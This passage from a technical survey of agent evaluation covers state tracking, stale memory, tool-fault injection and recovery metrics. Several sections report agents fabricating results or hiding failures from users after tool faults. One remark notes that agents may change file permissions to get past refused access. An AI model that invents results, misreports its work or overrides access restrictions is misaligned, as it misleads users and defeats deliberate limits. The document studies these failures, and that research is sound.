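For Qwen3-8B in eight-turn episodes, reasoning in the current turn lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which could be chance. In sixteen-turn episodes with seven toggles, keeping all earlier reasoning had a clearer effect of about 3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.1). Mouseli and Moayedi did not test which feature of the longer episodes caused the clearer effect.

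Reasoning did not reduce violations by making the agent move fewer files. When only commands were kept, Qwen3-8B archived 1.43 files per episode with reasoning and 0.82 without it, and completed 76% of the tasks rather than 44%. On 400 saved prompts, the model's own reasoning cut its violation rate from 49% to 6%, while a row of dots of the same length left it at 47%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the reduction either.

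### One event that makes a correct note wrong

The violation rate combines many situations, so Mouseli and Moayedi also isolated a single update. They chose moments when the agent had correctly noted a file's lock and nothing had since happened to that file. They then continued each history both with and without a new message announcing that the job had toggled the file. The toggle made the note wrong, and without it the note was still right. Everything before that point was identical, so a difference in the agent's next command should come from the announcement.

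In 75 of the histories for each model, the note said "unlocked" and the toggle locked the file. Qwen3-8B moved the file this many times out of 75:

| Reasons before acting | Earlier notes kept | No toggle (safe to move) | Toggle (unsafe to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 36 | 31 |
| Yes | No | 36 | 19 |
| Yes | Yes | 52 | 21 |

Without current reasoning, keeping the notes raised the number of unsafe moves from 10 to 31. Without the notes, the agent moved the file 10 times whether or not the file had just been locked. The toggle therefore had no net effect on its moves, and the lower count is not evidence that it tracked the lock better. It did check the file more often after the toggle (32 times, compared with 10). With the notes, the agent moved the file far more often, and it did so almost as often after the notes had become wrong.

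Update sensitivity is a better measure of whether the agent uses the current state than the count of unsafe moves. It is the change in the share of histories in which the agent moves the file, and it is positive when that change matches the new lock state. With notes and no reasoning, it was (36 − 31)/75, or 0.07, when the toggle locked the file, and 0.08 in another 75 histories where the toggle unlocked it. Current reasoning raised the average over both groups from 0.07 to 0.33. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average rose from 0.11 to 0.31.

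Even with reasoning and notes, Qwen3-8B made 21 unsafe moves. In all 21 cases, the job had already toggled the same file, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The model had apparently been confusing separate announcements about the same file.

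### Asking about the state and watching the action

It would take less work to stop the agent and ask it whether a file is locked. Mouseli and Moayedi did this and compared how likely the model was to answer "locked" or "unlocked". They used this comparison to give each file a "locked" score, then measured the chance that a locked file scores higher than an unlocked one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B got 0.99 for files whose last displayed value was still current. It got 0.28 for files whose last displayed value was wrong because of a later toggle, which means it tended to give the outdated answer.

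A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct action. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files that the history had last shown as locked and that had not been toggled since. Its answers about such files were almost perfect. Most of the 22.8% violation rate therefore comes from failing to act on a current value rather than from using an outdated one, so the paired branches are the better test of updating.

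Supplying the correct state also had a limited effect. When a table of every file's true lock appeared just before the command, the violation rate on the saved prompts fell from 49% to 32%, still well above the 6% with the model's own reasoning. The number of violations rose from 21 to 32 despite the lower rate, because the model checked less and attempted many more moves.

Qwen3-8B's actions depended heavily on what its reasoning concluded. Mouseli and Moayedi built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning between the two histories in each pair. The model never moved the locked file when given its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version.

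In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a different task, in which gpt-oss-20b navigated a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. They also tracked the model's preferred action as it reasoned. Only 14 of 682 changes of preference (2.1%) came with a change in whether the model's reports about the current state were correct.

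Asking an agent about the state of its environment can still be useful. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) asked agents in simulated physical environments yes-or-no questions, such as whether a key was in a box, and found that their answers correlated with their actions. That correlation may not hold on a new task, so a tester would still need to record the agent's actions to check it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a remembered fact becomes outdated. Its three kinds of question test whether the model notices the change, rejects a request that assumes the old fact, and applies the new fact to a later request. The third kind comes closest to testing behavior, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that *STALE* doesn't check whether an agent avoids making a tool call based on the outdated value.

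### Unannounced changes and larger models

The lock experiments used two small open models from one developer in one toy environment. Reasoning reduced violations in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the violation rates are not estimates for leading models. The models always had access to the full history, and the paired branches tested only one decision at a time.

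*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on simulated office software where a record changes without announcement. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the location of a session changes after the agent has seen it. The agent can reopen the original page at any time and is scored on its final booking. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases when the confirmation page gave no extra information, in 2 when the page displayed a reminder and a link to the record, and in 15 when it also displayed the new location. When the page displayed the reminder and link without the new location, the model followed the link only once in 16 cases.

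Opus 5 did much better on insurance claims, where the maximum payment changed before approval. It looked up the policy again in all ten cases and got all ten right. Claude Sonnet 5 got only one right, but nine when the approval page displayed the current policy. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, which may have prompted Opus 5 to check. These tests therefore measure whether an agent rechecks information that may have changed, and the wording of the task can affect that as much as the choice of model.

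If the record changes before the agent first reads it, the agent never holds an outdated value and the test is invalid. Kadu and colleagues trigger the change only after the software displays the old value, and they separately log what reached the model.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with files. The agent read a file containing an altered fact, and the software then restored the original. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly with no notice of the change, 26 with an alert that the file had changed, and 36 when it had to view the differences before answering. It answered all 40 correctly when nothing changed. The questions come from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia, and the restored facts are the real ones, so the model may have known some answers without noticing the change. Restoring an invented value, like the river's baseline, would rule that out.

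The score returned to 40 out of 40 when the harness detected the change and updated or removed the old text in the agent's context. As with persistence, a good result may therefore be due to the harness.

### Starting from unfinished or incorrect work

An agent may also start with state it didn't create. For *ClawForge*, Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 362 command-line tasks involving task lists, calendars, email and files. Many of the tasks begin with partial, stale or conflicting work already in place. The researchers tested seven models in May 2026, grading both the final state and visible effects such as sent emails.

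In one group of tasks, the agent resumes an interrupted job. Typically, the right task is already on the board, the right meeting is in the calendar and draft notes exist, so only a handover file and a summary email are missing. The agent fails if it creates a second copy of the task or meeting. Success ranged from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the model inspected the existing work before it started.

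In another group of tests, some of the existing work is wrong, and the agent has to retire an outdated task, create a corrected one and schedule a matching meeting. No model completed more than about 17% of these tests. In many runs, the agent did only part of the job, such as creating the new task but leaving the old one in place.

It is unclear whether outdated state causes the low scores. Models also completed only 3% to 17% of the "release gate" tasks, and the published example of these tasks starts with none of the required items in place. In that example, the agent is told to confirm the current model setting, but to pass it must switch to a particular model that does not appear in the instructions. Some failures may come from unstated requirements or from the number of things to finish. Measuring how much difficulty the existing state adds would require a matched version of each task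 with the same goal but no outdated item, which ClawForge lacks.

### Adding a change to a persistence test

The river task can include one. The tester runs the agent until it has computed the baseline, then continues from the same history with and without the notice about the faulty gauge. The first year's readings stay closed off, so the agent has to add 0.21 to the baseline it already has. Its threshold then distinguishes errors that a persistence score would miss or combine:

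| What the agent does | Threshold without the notice | Threshold with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the baseline and corrects it | 3.14 | 3.35 |
| Keeps the baseline but doesn't correct it | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Uses the neighbouring river's average and doesn't correct it | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Uses the neighbouring river's average but applies the correction | 3.41 | 3.62 |

A persistence score covers only the middle column, where an agent that never updates anything looks perfect. The last column isn't enough on its own, because the notice may remind the agent of a baseline it would otherwise have lost. A third branch should include a notice of a fault in another river's gauge. An agent that also adds 0.21 there is reacting to the notice without checking whether it applies.

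When an agent has many saved notes, the tester can make some of them outdated and leave the others valid. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) does this by changing the environment unannounced, and inspects the notes as well as the task results. The agents kept much of what was still valid but left some outdated notes uncorrected. Agents that interacted more with the environment after a change did not always try more often to correct their notes, so the number of interactions in the log is a poor measure of updating.

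## Injecting tool faults and checking whether the agent notices

To measure recovery, every agent must face failures under the same conditions, but real services fail too rarely and unpredictably for this. Testers therefore inject faults using software that intercepts a chosen tool call and returns an error message or a wrong result instead of the real result.

### Designing a fault

Suppose a tester sets the river agent's request for August to fail. The fault tests recovery only if the agent makes that request. An agent that downloads the whole year from another source never triggers the fault, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can recover.

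In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) attach each fault to the first call that uses a given tool and contains given text, such as a file name. In 118 of their 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent never made such a call. In 84 of the 307 runs where a fault should have degraded a result, the fault fired but changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Their results include all these runs, so they probably understate the damage that the faults did.

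In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) instead dropped the 226 runs in which the planned fault never fired. This makes the faults harder to compare because timeouts fired in 99% of their runs but missing tools in only 71%, so the remaining runs no longer have the same mix of tasks and models across faults.

Two other designs make agents more likely to encounter the fault. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attaches it to a group of interchangeable tools, and the first one the agent calls fails. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts every agent from the same recorded history, in which the fault has already happened. It uses 167 of these histories, built from e-commerce workflows, each in three versions: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an obvious failure. All agents then face the same problem at the same point, but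 they inherit earlier steps they did not choose.

The timing of a fault also affects the result. In the *RITE* tests, agents noticed 26.4% of the wrong values near the start of a workflow and 17.5% of those in the middle. Yet they completed only 30.9% of the tasks with early errors, compared with 38.4% of those with errors in the middle. An early error can affect more later steps, which may outweigh the advantage of being easier to notice. Only 26 of the histories had the error in the middle, so the difference between early and middle errors is uncertain.

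The tester must also decide whether a failed call takes effect. In *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a call that returns an error never changes the data, so the agent can safely resend it. But in a real timeout, the service may have saved the August readings before the reply got lost, and resending the request would then save them twice. A test in which resending is always safe cannot identify agents that create such duplicates.

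Finally, the tester decides how long the fault lasts. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, a temporary fault has a 50% chance of clearing at each retry. An agent that retries once recovers half the time, and one that retries twice recovers 75% of the time. Two agents that behave identically can therefore get different scores by luck. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues decide before each run whether the original tool can still work, the agent must switch to another tool, or no route to the goal remains. Temporary faults still occur at random, but they cannot block the last route to the goal.

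Seven models did worse with these faults than in clean runs in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The test is severe because up to 40% of calls can fail. It excludes runs where no route to completing the task remained, because the original benchmarks give no credit for correctly stopping.

### The right response to each fault

ToolMaze, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026, classifies faults by two properties. An explicit fault comes with an error message, while a silent fault returns a well-formed result with wrong content. A transient fault goes away when the agent tries again, while a permanent one doesn't. Together these properties determine what the agent should do:

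| Fault | Example on the river task | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | The API reports that it is busy | Wait and resend the same request |
| Explicit, permanent | The API reports that the data source has closed | Use another source, or stop and report that August is missing |
| Silent, transient | The API once returns an August temperature instead of a river level | Discard the result and request it again |
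| Silent, permanent | Every request for August returns the temperature | Discard the result and use another source, or stop and report the problem |

The error message from an explicit fault often indicates whether to retry. ToolMaze uses messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" for transient faults and "Tool Permanently Removed" for permanent ones. A silent fault has no error message, so the agent has to notice the wrong result and then repeat the call to find out whether the fault persists.

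The rejected date format in the original river task doesn't fit neatly into this table, because the right response is to correct the request.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies faults by where they arise. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, has five categories: outdated documentation, arguments that change on the way to the tool, failures while the tool runs, results in an unexpected form, and conflicts between sources. Every task remains solvable. In June 2026, the best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 72.7% when only the form of the result had changed but 28.3% when the arguments had changed. These categories help an engineer locate a weakness. The ToolMaze grid is more useful for judging whether the agent chose the right response, because a failure while a tool runs may call for either a retry or a different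 tool.

### Recovery when every valid route is known

ToolMaze has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Zhu and colleagues run each task once without a fault and once with each of the four types, giving 2,000 test cases. The tasks have four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks at each level:

| Level | Structure | Average steps | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One chain with no alternatives | 5.3 | 1 |
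| C2 | One step has a substitute, which may be a single tool or several tools | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | One group of steps has a different group as a substitute | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Several such choices in one task | 11.0 | 6 on average |

A language model first builds a task's dependency graph from the available tools. Software then lists every valid route through the graph before a model writes the user's request. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the task stays in the benchmark only if the two graphs match. Because the valid routes are known in advance, a tester can distinguish a sensible change of route from a random series of tool calls.

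Each faulty response is also fixed in advance, so every model receives the same one for a given task and fault type. The silent faults must be detectable by common sense, without looking anything up. Examples include a negative price, a stated total of ten items when only two are listed, and Tokyo's weather when the request was for Beijing's.

The recovery rate includes only runs in which the agent met the fault:

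$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs that met the fault and recovered}}{\text{runs that met the fault}}.$$

Recovery means successfully retrying after a transient fault, taking another valid route, or stopping when none exists. ToolMaze measures recovery separately from task completion because an agent can recover from the fault and then make an unrelated mistake.

ToolMaze also has a recovery cost, which compares the number of calls after the fault with the smallest number that would have worked. If four calls were enough and the agent succeeded with eight, the cost is 0.5. If it failed, the cost is 1. But Zhu and colleagues average this cost over all runs and assign zero to any run that never met the fault, which favors agents that fail before reaching it. On C1 tasks with permanent silent faults, Qwen3.5-35B recovered in 6.4% of the runs that met the fault and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in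 12.6%, yet Qwen had the lower average cost, 0.77 compared with 0.92. These figures imply that Qwen met the fault in about 78 of 100 runs and Claude in about 95, which explains Qwen's lower average.

Average task success for two of the nine models, with and without a warning in the prompt, was:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
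| No fault | 77.0% | – | 71.25% | – |
| Explicit, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, transient | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.25% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Calling the tool again would have fixed both kinds of transient fault, but Claude's success rate was 49.0% with explicit faults and 5.75% with silent ones. The tasks were the same and the wrong results were supposed to be obvious, so the most likely explanation is that Claude usually accepted them.

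The warning told the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data. It advised checking that fields were present and values were reasonable, and stopping to report the problem if no available tool could complete a required step. With this warning, Claude scored nearly as well under explicit transient faults as it did without faults. Its score under silent transient faults rose almost fivefold but remained far below its score without faults.

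Some of the benefit came from telling the agent the rules of the test. On C1 tasks with a permanent fault, the only right response is to stop, but the standard prompt never mentions stopping and tells the agent to complete every part of the task. Gemini's success on C1 tasks with explicit permanent faults rose from 9% with that prompt to 60% with the warning. The low score without the warning is therefore weak evidence that Gemini cannot recognise when a task cannot be completed.

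Zhu and colleagues also compared six open models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in parameters, clean success rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points, a 3.66-fold difference. They interpret this as a sign that recovery is a separate ability that larger models don't automatically acquire.

I would not treat the 3.66 ratio as a general law of scale, because the six models come from several developers and differ in much more than size. Comparing the 397-billion-parameter and 35-billion-parameter models within the Qwen3.5 family is closer to a test of size alone. The larger model's clean score was 0.5 points higher in one round of testing and 6.5 points higher in another. Its average recovery rate was 0.1 points higher without the warning and about 3 points higher with it. These differences are too small and unstable to support a precise ratio. The evidence that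 silent faults are much harder than explicit ones is stronger, because that gap appeared in every model tested.

### Scoring noticing, replanning and recovery separately

An agent can fail to recover because it never noticed the fault or because it noticed but responded badly. ToolMaze's recovery rate combines these two problems. In October 2026, Kraishan scored four parts of the response separately:

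- **Noticing:** the agent treats the result as a problem in what it writes next.
- **Replanning:** its next action uses a different tool or different arguments.
- **Recovery:** the final state matches that of a clean run by the same model on the same task.
- **Repetition:** it calls the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault.

The test used 24 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3. Three of the four faults were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. The fourth silently changed a result, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or deleting an item from a list.

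A model judge decided whether the agent had noticed a fault. It was given one tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but was not told whether a fault had occurred. Its verdicts agreed with a human's on 85.9% of 92 runs.

Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones. In clean runs where the call under review had succeeded, they still reported a problem 26.8% of the time. Some of the apparent detections in faulted runs must therefore have had other causes. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of those runs anyway, the share of silent faults that they actually detected is

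$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44.$$

The same correction gives about 88% for explicit faults. It assumes that unrelated reports are equally common with and without a fault, so 44% is only a rough estimate.

Detection rates for the three explicit faults were within one point of each other, although the faults require different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react mainly to the error message and less to whether the content makes sense. Timeouts and silent faults both occurred at a median of step 2, so timing is unlikely to explain the difference in their detection rates.

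The models with thinking noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups showed no clear difference in recovery. The lower noticing score may be partly due to the test, which counts a fault as missed if the agent notices it but doesn't mention it.

Adding an instruction to check every result had no clear effect on either version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The warning in ToolMaze did help considerably, but it was much more specific about what to check and what to do, and the silent faults there were more obvious. A price that is 30% too high may look normal, unlike a price of −50 dollars.

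Agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type. Calls with identical arguments made up only a small part of this, at 0.8% to 1.8%. Counting every repeated call as a useless loop would therefore penalise agents that were trying different arguments.

### Recovery when clean runs disagree

In Kraishan's test, an agent has recovered from a fault if it ends in the same state as a clean run, which has no injected faults. But two clean runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so even a fault with no effect would produce a recovery rate of about 63%.

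Even a fairly reliable agent can show agreement this low. Suppose an agent reaches the correct state in 80% of runs and makes a different mistake in each of the others. Two runs then match only when both are correct, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Scoring recovery by whether the runs match also counts the agent as having failed to recover when the clean run was wrong and the faulted run was right.

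| Condition | Final state matched a clean run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed argument | 59.2% |
| Silent wrong value | 60.4% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Agents failed in 40% of the runs with timeouts, but this was only 3.7 points more than in the clean runs (first row), so most of those failures shouldn't be attributed to the timeouts. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The other faults may also have done some harm, since results varied so much between clean runs that the test could easily miss a small effect.

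Another limitation is that the 60.4% recovery rate for silent faults may include runs in which the agent gave the user wrong information. The injected fault changed what the agent read but not the underlying database. If the agent told the user a wrong price without changing any records, the final state could still match the clean run and count as recovery.

Agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6% of runs) or not (55.7%). But this comparison mixes different types of fault, and silent faults were easier to miss and less harmful to the final state than a missing tool. Among faults of the same type, noticing was associated with better recovery, but the association was no longer statistically clear after Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

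### Whether the agent had evidence of the fault

A silent fault may leave the agent with no way to notice it. If an API returns a river level of 7.1 feet instead of 7.4 and nothing else in view contradicts it, using the wrong figure is not a failure to respond to evidence. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, set out a condition for making that accusation: evidence against the false value must have appeared before the agent first used it. If *T*<sub>E</sub> is the step at which enough contrary evidence is in the agent's context, and *T*<sub>S</sub> the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, the condition is

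$$T_E < T_S.$$

The evidence must concern the same item as the faulty result, come from a source at least as authoritative, and be enough to contradict that result using only what the agent can know. It isn't enough that the agent could get the evidence by calling a tool, because it may never make that call.

In one of the four faults, the agent tries to change a flight booking and the tool reports success, but the booking remains unchanged. The agent can discover this by opening the booking again. It may check before telling the customer that the change went through, afterwards, or not at all.

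He and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using only tasks that each model had first solved without a fault. The main results for the booking fault, calculated from the shares they publish for each model, were:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs that relied on the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the reported success | 57 | 17 |
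| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Agents relied on the false success in 101 of 141 runs (72%). Contrary evidence appeared in 44 of those 101 runs, but in only 17 did it appear in time for the agent to use it. Only those 17 runs show agents disregarding available evidence. They make up 30% of the 57 runs in which the agent had such evidence in time, so the overall figure of 72% greatly overstates how often agents disregard evidence they have.

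In the other 84 failures, the agent relied on the success message without first checking the booking. Better use of evidence wouldn't fix these failures, because the agent had none. Luna checked the booking in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30. The harness and tools can also affect whether an agent checks. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to read the booking again cut the number of runs in which the agent got evidence in time from 54 of 115 to none, and raised the number in which it relied on the false success message from 76 to all 115.

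Another fault moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight, which was still visible in the same record. The agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs. This is stronger evidence than the booking result that the agents failed to check consistency, because it doesn't depend on whether they chose to make another call.

When a number has changed by 20%, the agent may have nothing to compare it with, so some of the 41% of silent faults that agents missed in Kraishan's results may have been undetectable at that point. ToolMaze reduces this problem by making its errors obvious, and the *RITE* tests leave out outdated values because the agent would need earlier evidence to recognise them.

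Agents can also correct a false belief after they have acted on it. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false success at the end. By then it had already told the customer that the flight was changed, and a correction doesn't undo anything the customer did in between. When the evidence came in time, the agent still endorsed the false success at the end in 14 of the 17 runs.

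### Noticing a wrong result and using it anyway

The *RITE* tests track what happens after an agent notices a wrong value. The agent can usually get the correct value by repeating the original call. In October 2026, ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the inherited value was correct and 28% to 40% when it was silently wrong.

The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study noticed only 21% to 34% of the silent errors. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 58.8% in Kraishan's study, because Zhang and colleagues count an error as noticed only if the agent identifies the problem and acts on it. Among runs that met this requirement, agents completed 65.5% of the tasks when they repeated the original call and 38.7% when they didn't.

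An agent could still fail after recovering the correct value. In one run, the agent recovered the correct times of comments on a live video and used them in its next call, but then changed how it defined the opening period and selected the wrong comment. Zhang and colleagues also tested an extra step that required three of the models to consider whether each result was trustworthy. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their final success improved much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not improve.

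Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that where a tester looks for signs that an agent noticed a fault can completely change the result. They altered the results of web searches, calculations and summaries by other models. When search results contained a plausible wrong answer, 14 models adopted it 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching.

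An agent may notice a fault and still give a wrong answer. When two Qwen3 models adopted a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a wrong search result or calculation warned the user. A tester who read only the final answers would conclude that the agents almost never noticed the faults, even though the reasoning suggests that the two Qwen3 models usually did.

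Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong calculations when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same figures. The set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to a tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust in the tool. Still, a test that puts wrong information directly in the prompt may greatly underestimate how often an agent would accept it from a tool.

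### Made-up results after a tool fails

When an agent cannot recover, its report to the user matters. In November 2026, Kaynar and colleagues classified 2,100 runs as correct answers, fabricated answers or honest failures. An agent fabricates an answer when it states a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and fails honestly when it reports that the information is unavailable or gives no result.

Agents were tested on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Some faults, such as denied access to a file, came from the operating system.

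| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek and Claude had similar success rates, but Claude fabricated more than three times as often.

Partial results led to the most fabrication, at 38.3% of runs. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. When agents were refused access to a file, they fabricated results in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

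To check whether the content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. This supports their explanation that agents accept incomplete data because it looks valid.

However, "fabricated" covers two behaviors. An agent that invents a sales figure after the tool refuses access has no basis for its answer. If the tool instead returns a truncated table, the agent may add up the rows correctly and have had no sign that others were missing. Under the condition in *SSCBench*, this second agent disregarded evidence only if it had seen something that revealed the missing rows.

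Kaynar and colleagues found that fault type explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model about 4%, leaving most of it unexplained. These results give only modest support to their conclusion that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model.

Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% without changing the success rate. Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't realise data is missing has no reason to follow the instruction.

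Adding a second model to monitor the agent and software to compare the agent's answers with the tool results reduced fabrication to 10.8% overall. The rate was still 32.1% when tools returned partial results, because a sum of incomplete rows matches the rows the agent received.

The harness's permissions also affected recovery. DeepSeek's success rate after being refused access to a file rose from 9.7% to 81.9% when agents could change the file's settings. Testers have to decide in advance whether this counts as recovery, because changing a setting may be a reasonable repair in a test folder but could override a deliberate restriction on a company's computer.

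Grading the final answer also distinguishes two runs of the river task that leave the same incomplete file because the agent could not get the August readings. An agent that presents 14 January as the only high day of the year has stated an unsupported result as fact. If it gives the same date but reports that August is missing, the user knows that the list may be incomplete.

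## Separating recovery from the ability to do the task at all

If an agent fails a task even when no tool errors occur, failing it again after a tool rejects a request is not evidence of poor recovery. A recovery rate based only on runs with tool errors still counts the second failure as a failed recovery, so an agent that struggles with the task itself appears to be bad at handling errors.

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) reports a recovery rate of this kind. A ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered (81%). A Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). There was no matching fault-free run for each fault, so Reflexion's lower rate could reflect weaker recovery, tasks it would have failed anyway, or chance.

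The benchmark also varies the wording of its 20 tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, so comparisons of clean and faulted runs need to use the same wording. Among the faults tested one type at a time, rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, did the most harm. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs (93.75%) with rate limits and 79 of 80 (98.75%) with timeouts, a difference of only four runs.

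### Pairing each faulted run with a clean one

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran every task twice with the same settings and the same random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a run). One run was clean and the other had a fault. Let *S* mean that a run succeeds, *F* that it contains a fault, and *C* that the paired clean run succeeded. Then

$$P(S \mid F) = P(C)\,P(S \mid F, C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(S \mid F, \text{not } C).$$

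The left side is unconditional recovery, the success rate over all faulted runs. Conditional recovery is *P*(*S* | *F*, *C*), the success rate over only the faulted runs whose clean partner succeeded.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, both with and without a fault. Without the fault, the first agent completes 90 tasks and the second completes 50. With the fault, each agent completes only 45, all of which it also completed without the fault. Both agents therefore have an unconditional recovery rate of 45%. Conditional recovery counts only the tasks an agent completes without the fault. It is 50% for the first agent and 90% for the second, so the second agent is much better at handling the fault even though it is worse at the tasks.

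UndoBench's main study used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, copying stored files and paging an engineer. Sah and colleagues ran them with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in two agent frameworks, with three ways of handling errors and 20 seeds. This gave 2,880 pairs of runs:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success in clean runs | 2,406 of 2,880 | 83.54% |
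| Unconditional recovery | 1,124 of 2,880 | 39.03% |
| Conditional recovery | 1,124 of 2,406 | 46.72% |

Both recovery rates have the same numerator because no faulted run succeeded when its clean partner had failed. The last term of the formula is therefore zero, leaving 0.8354 × 0.4672 = 0.390. Of the 1,756 faulted runs that failed, 474 (27%) had a clean partner that also failed. Only the other 1,282 failures are evidence of poor recovery, provided that their clean partners did not succeed by luck.

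### When the write succeeds but the reply never arrives

The fault in this study was a lost acknowledgement, in which a service carries out a request but its reply never reaches the agent. If the agent resends a request to renew a subscription, for example, the customer pays twice.

Checking only that the subscription was renewed would miss a second payment. Sah and colleagues therefore log every change that the services make and fail any run with a duplicate change. Under naive retry, which resends a failed call up to three times, duplicates occurred in 512 of 960 runs (53.33%).

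With naive retry, conditional recovery was 100% on three workflows, 0% on five and between 40% and 65% on another three. The five workflows at 0% had no protection against repeated requests, and all 400 of their runs produced a duplicate. On one of the workflows at 100%, the agent creates a release tag in Git. Git rejects a second tag with the same name, so the retry did no harm. The overall figure of 46.72% therefore depends heavily on which services are in the test.

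A common protection is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service can recognise repeats and carry out the request only once. Adding keys raised conditional recovery from 42.77% to 53.49%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 0 to 24 percentage points. Only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised the keys. In a later experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, Sah and colleagues made the services in all 12 workflows recognise them. Conditional recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, with no duplicates. The models were the same, so most of their earlier failures came from the missing protection.

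Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent called any tool, because the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response. In the other four, the service ignored the repeated request as intended, but the model then produced an unusable tool call.

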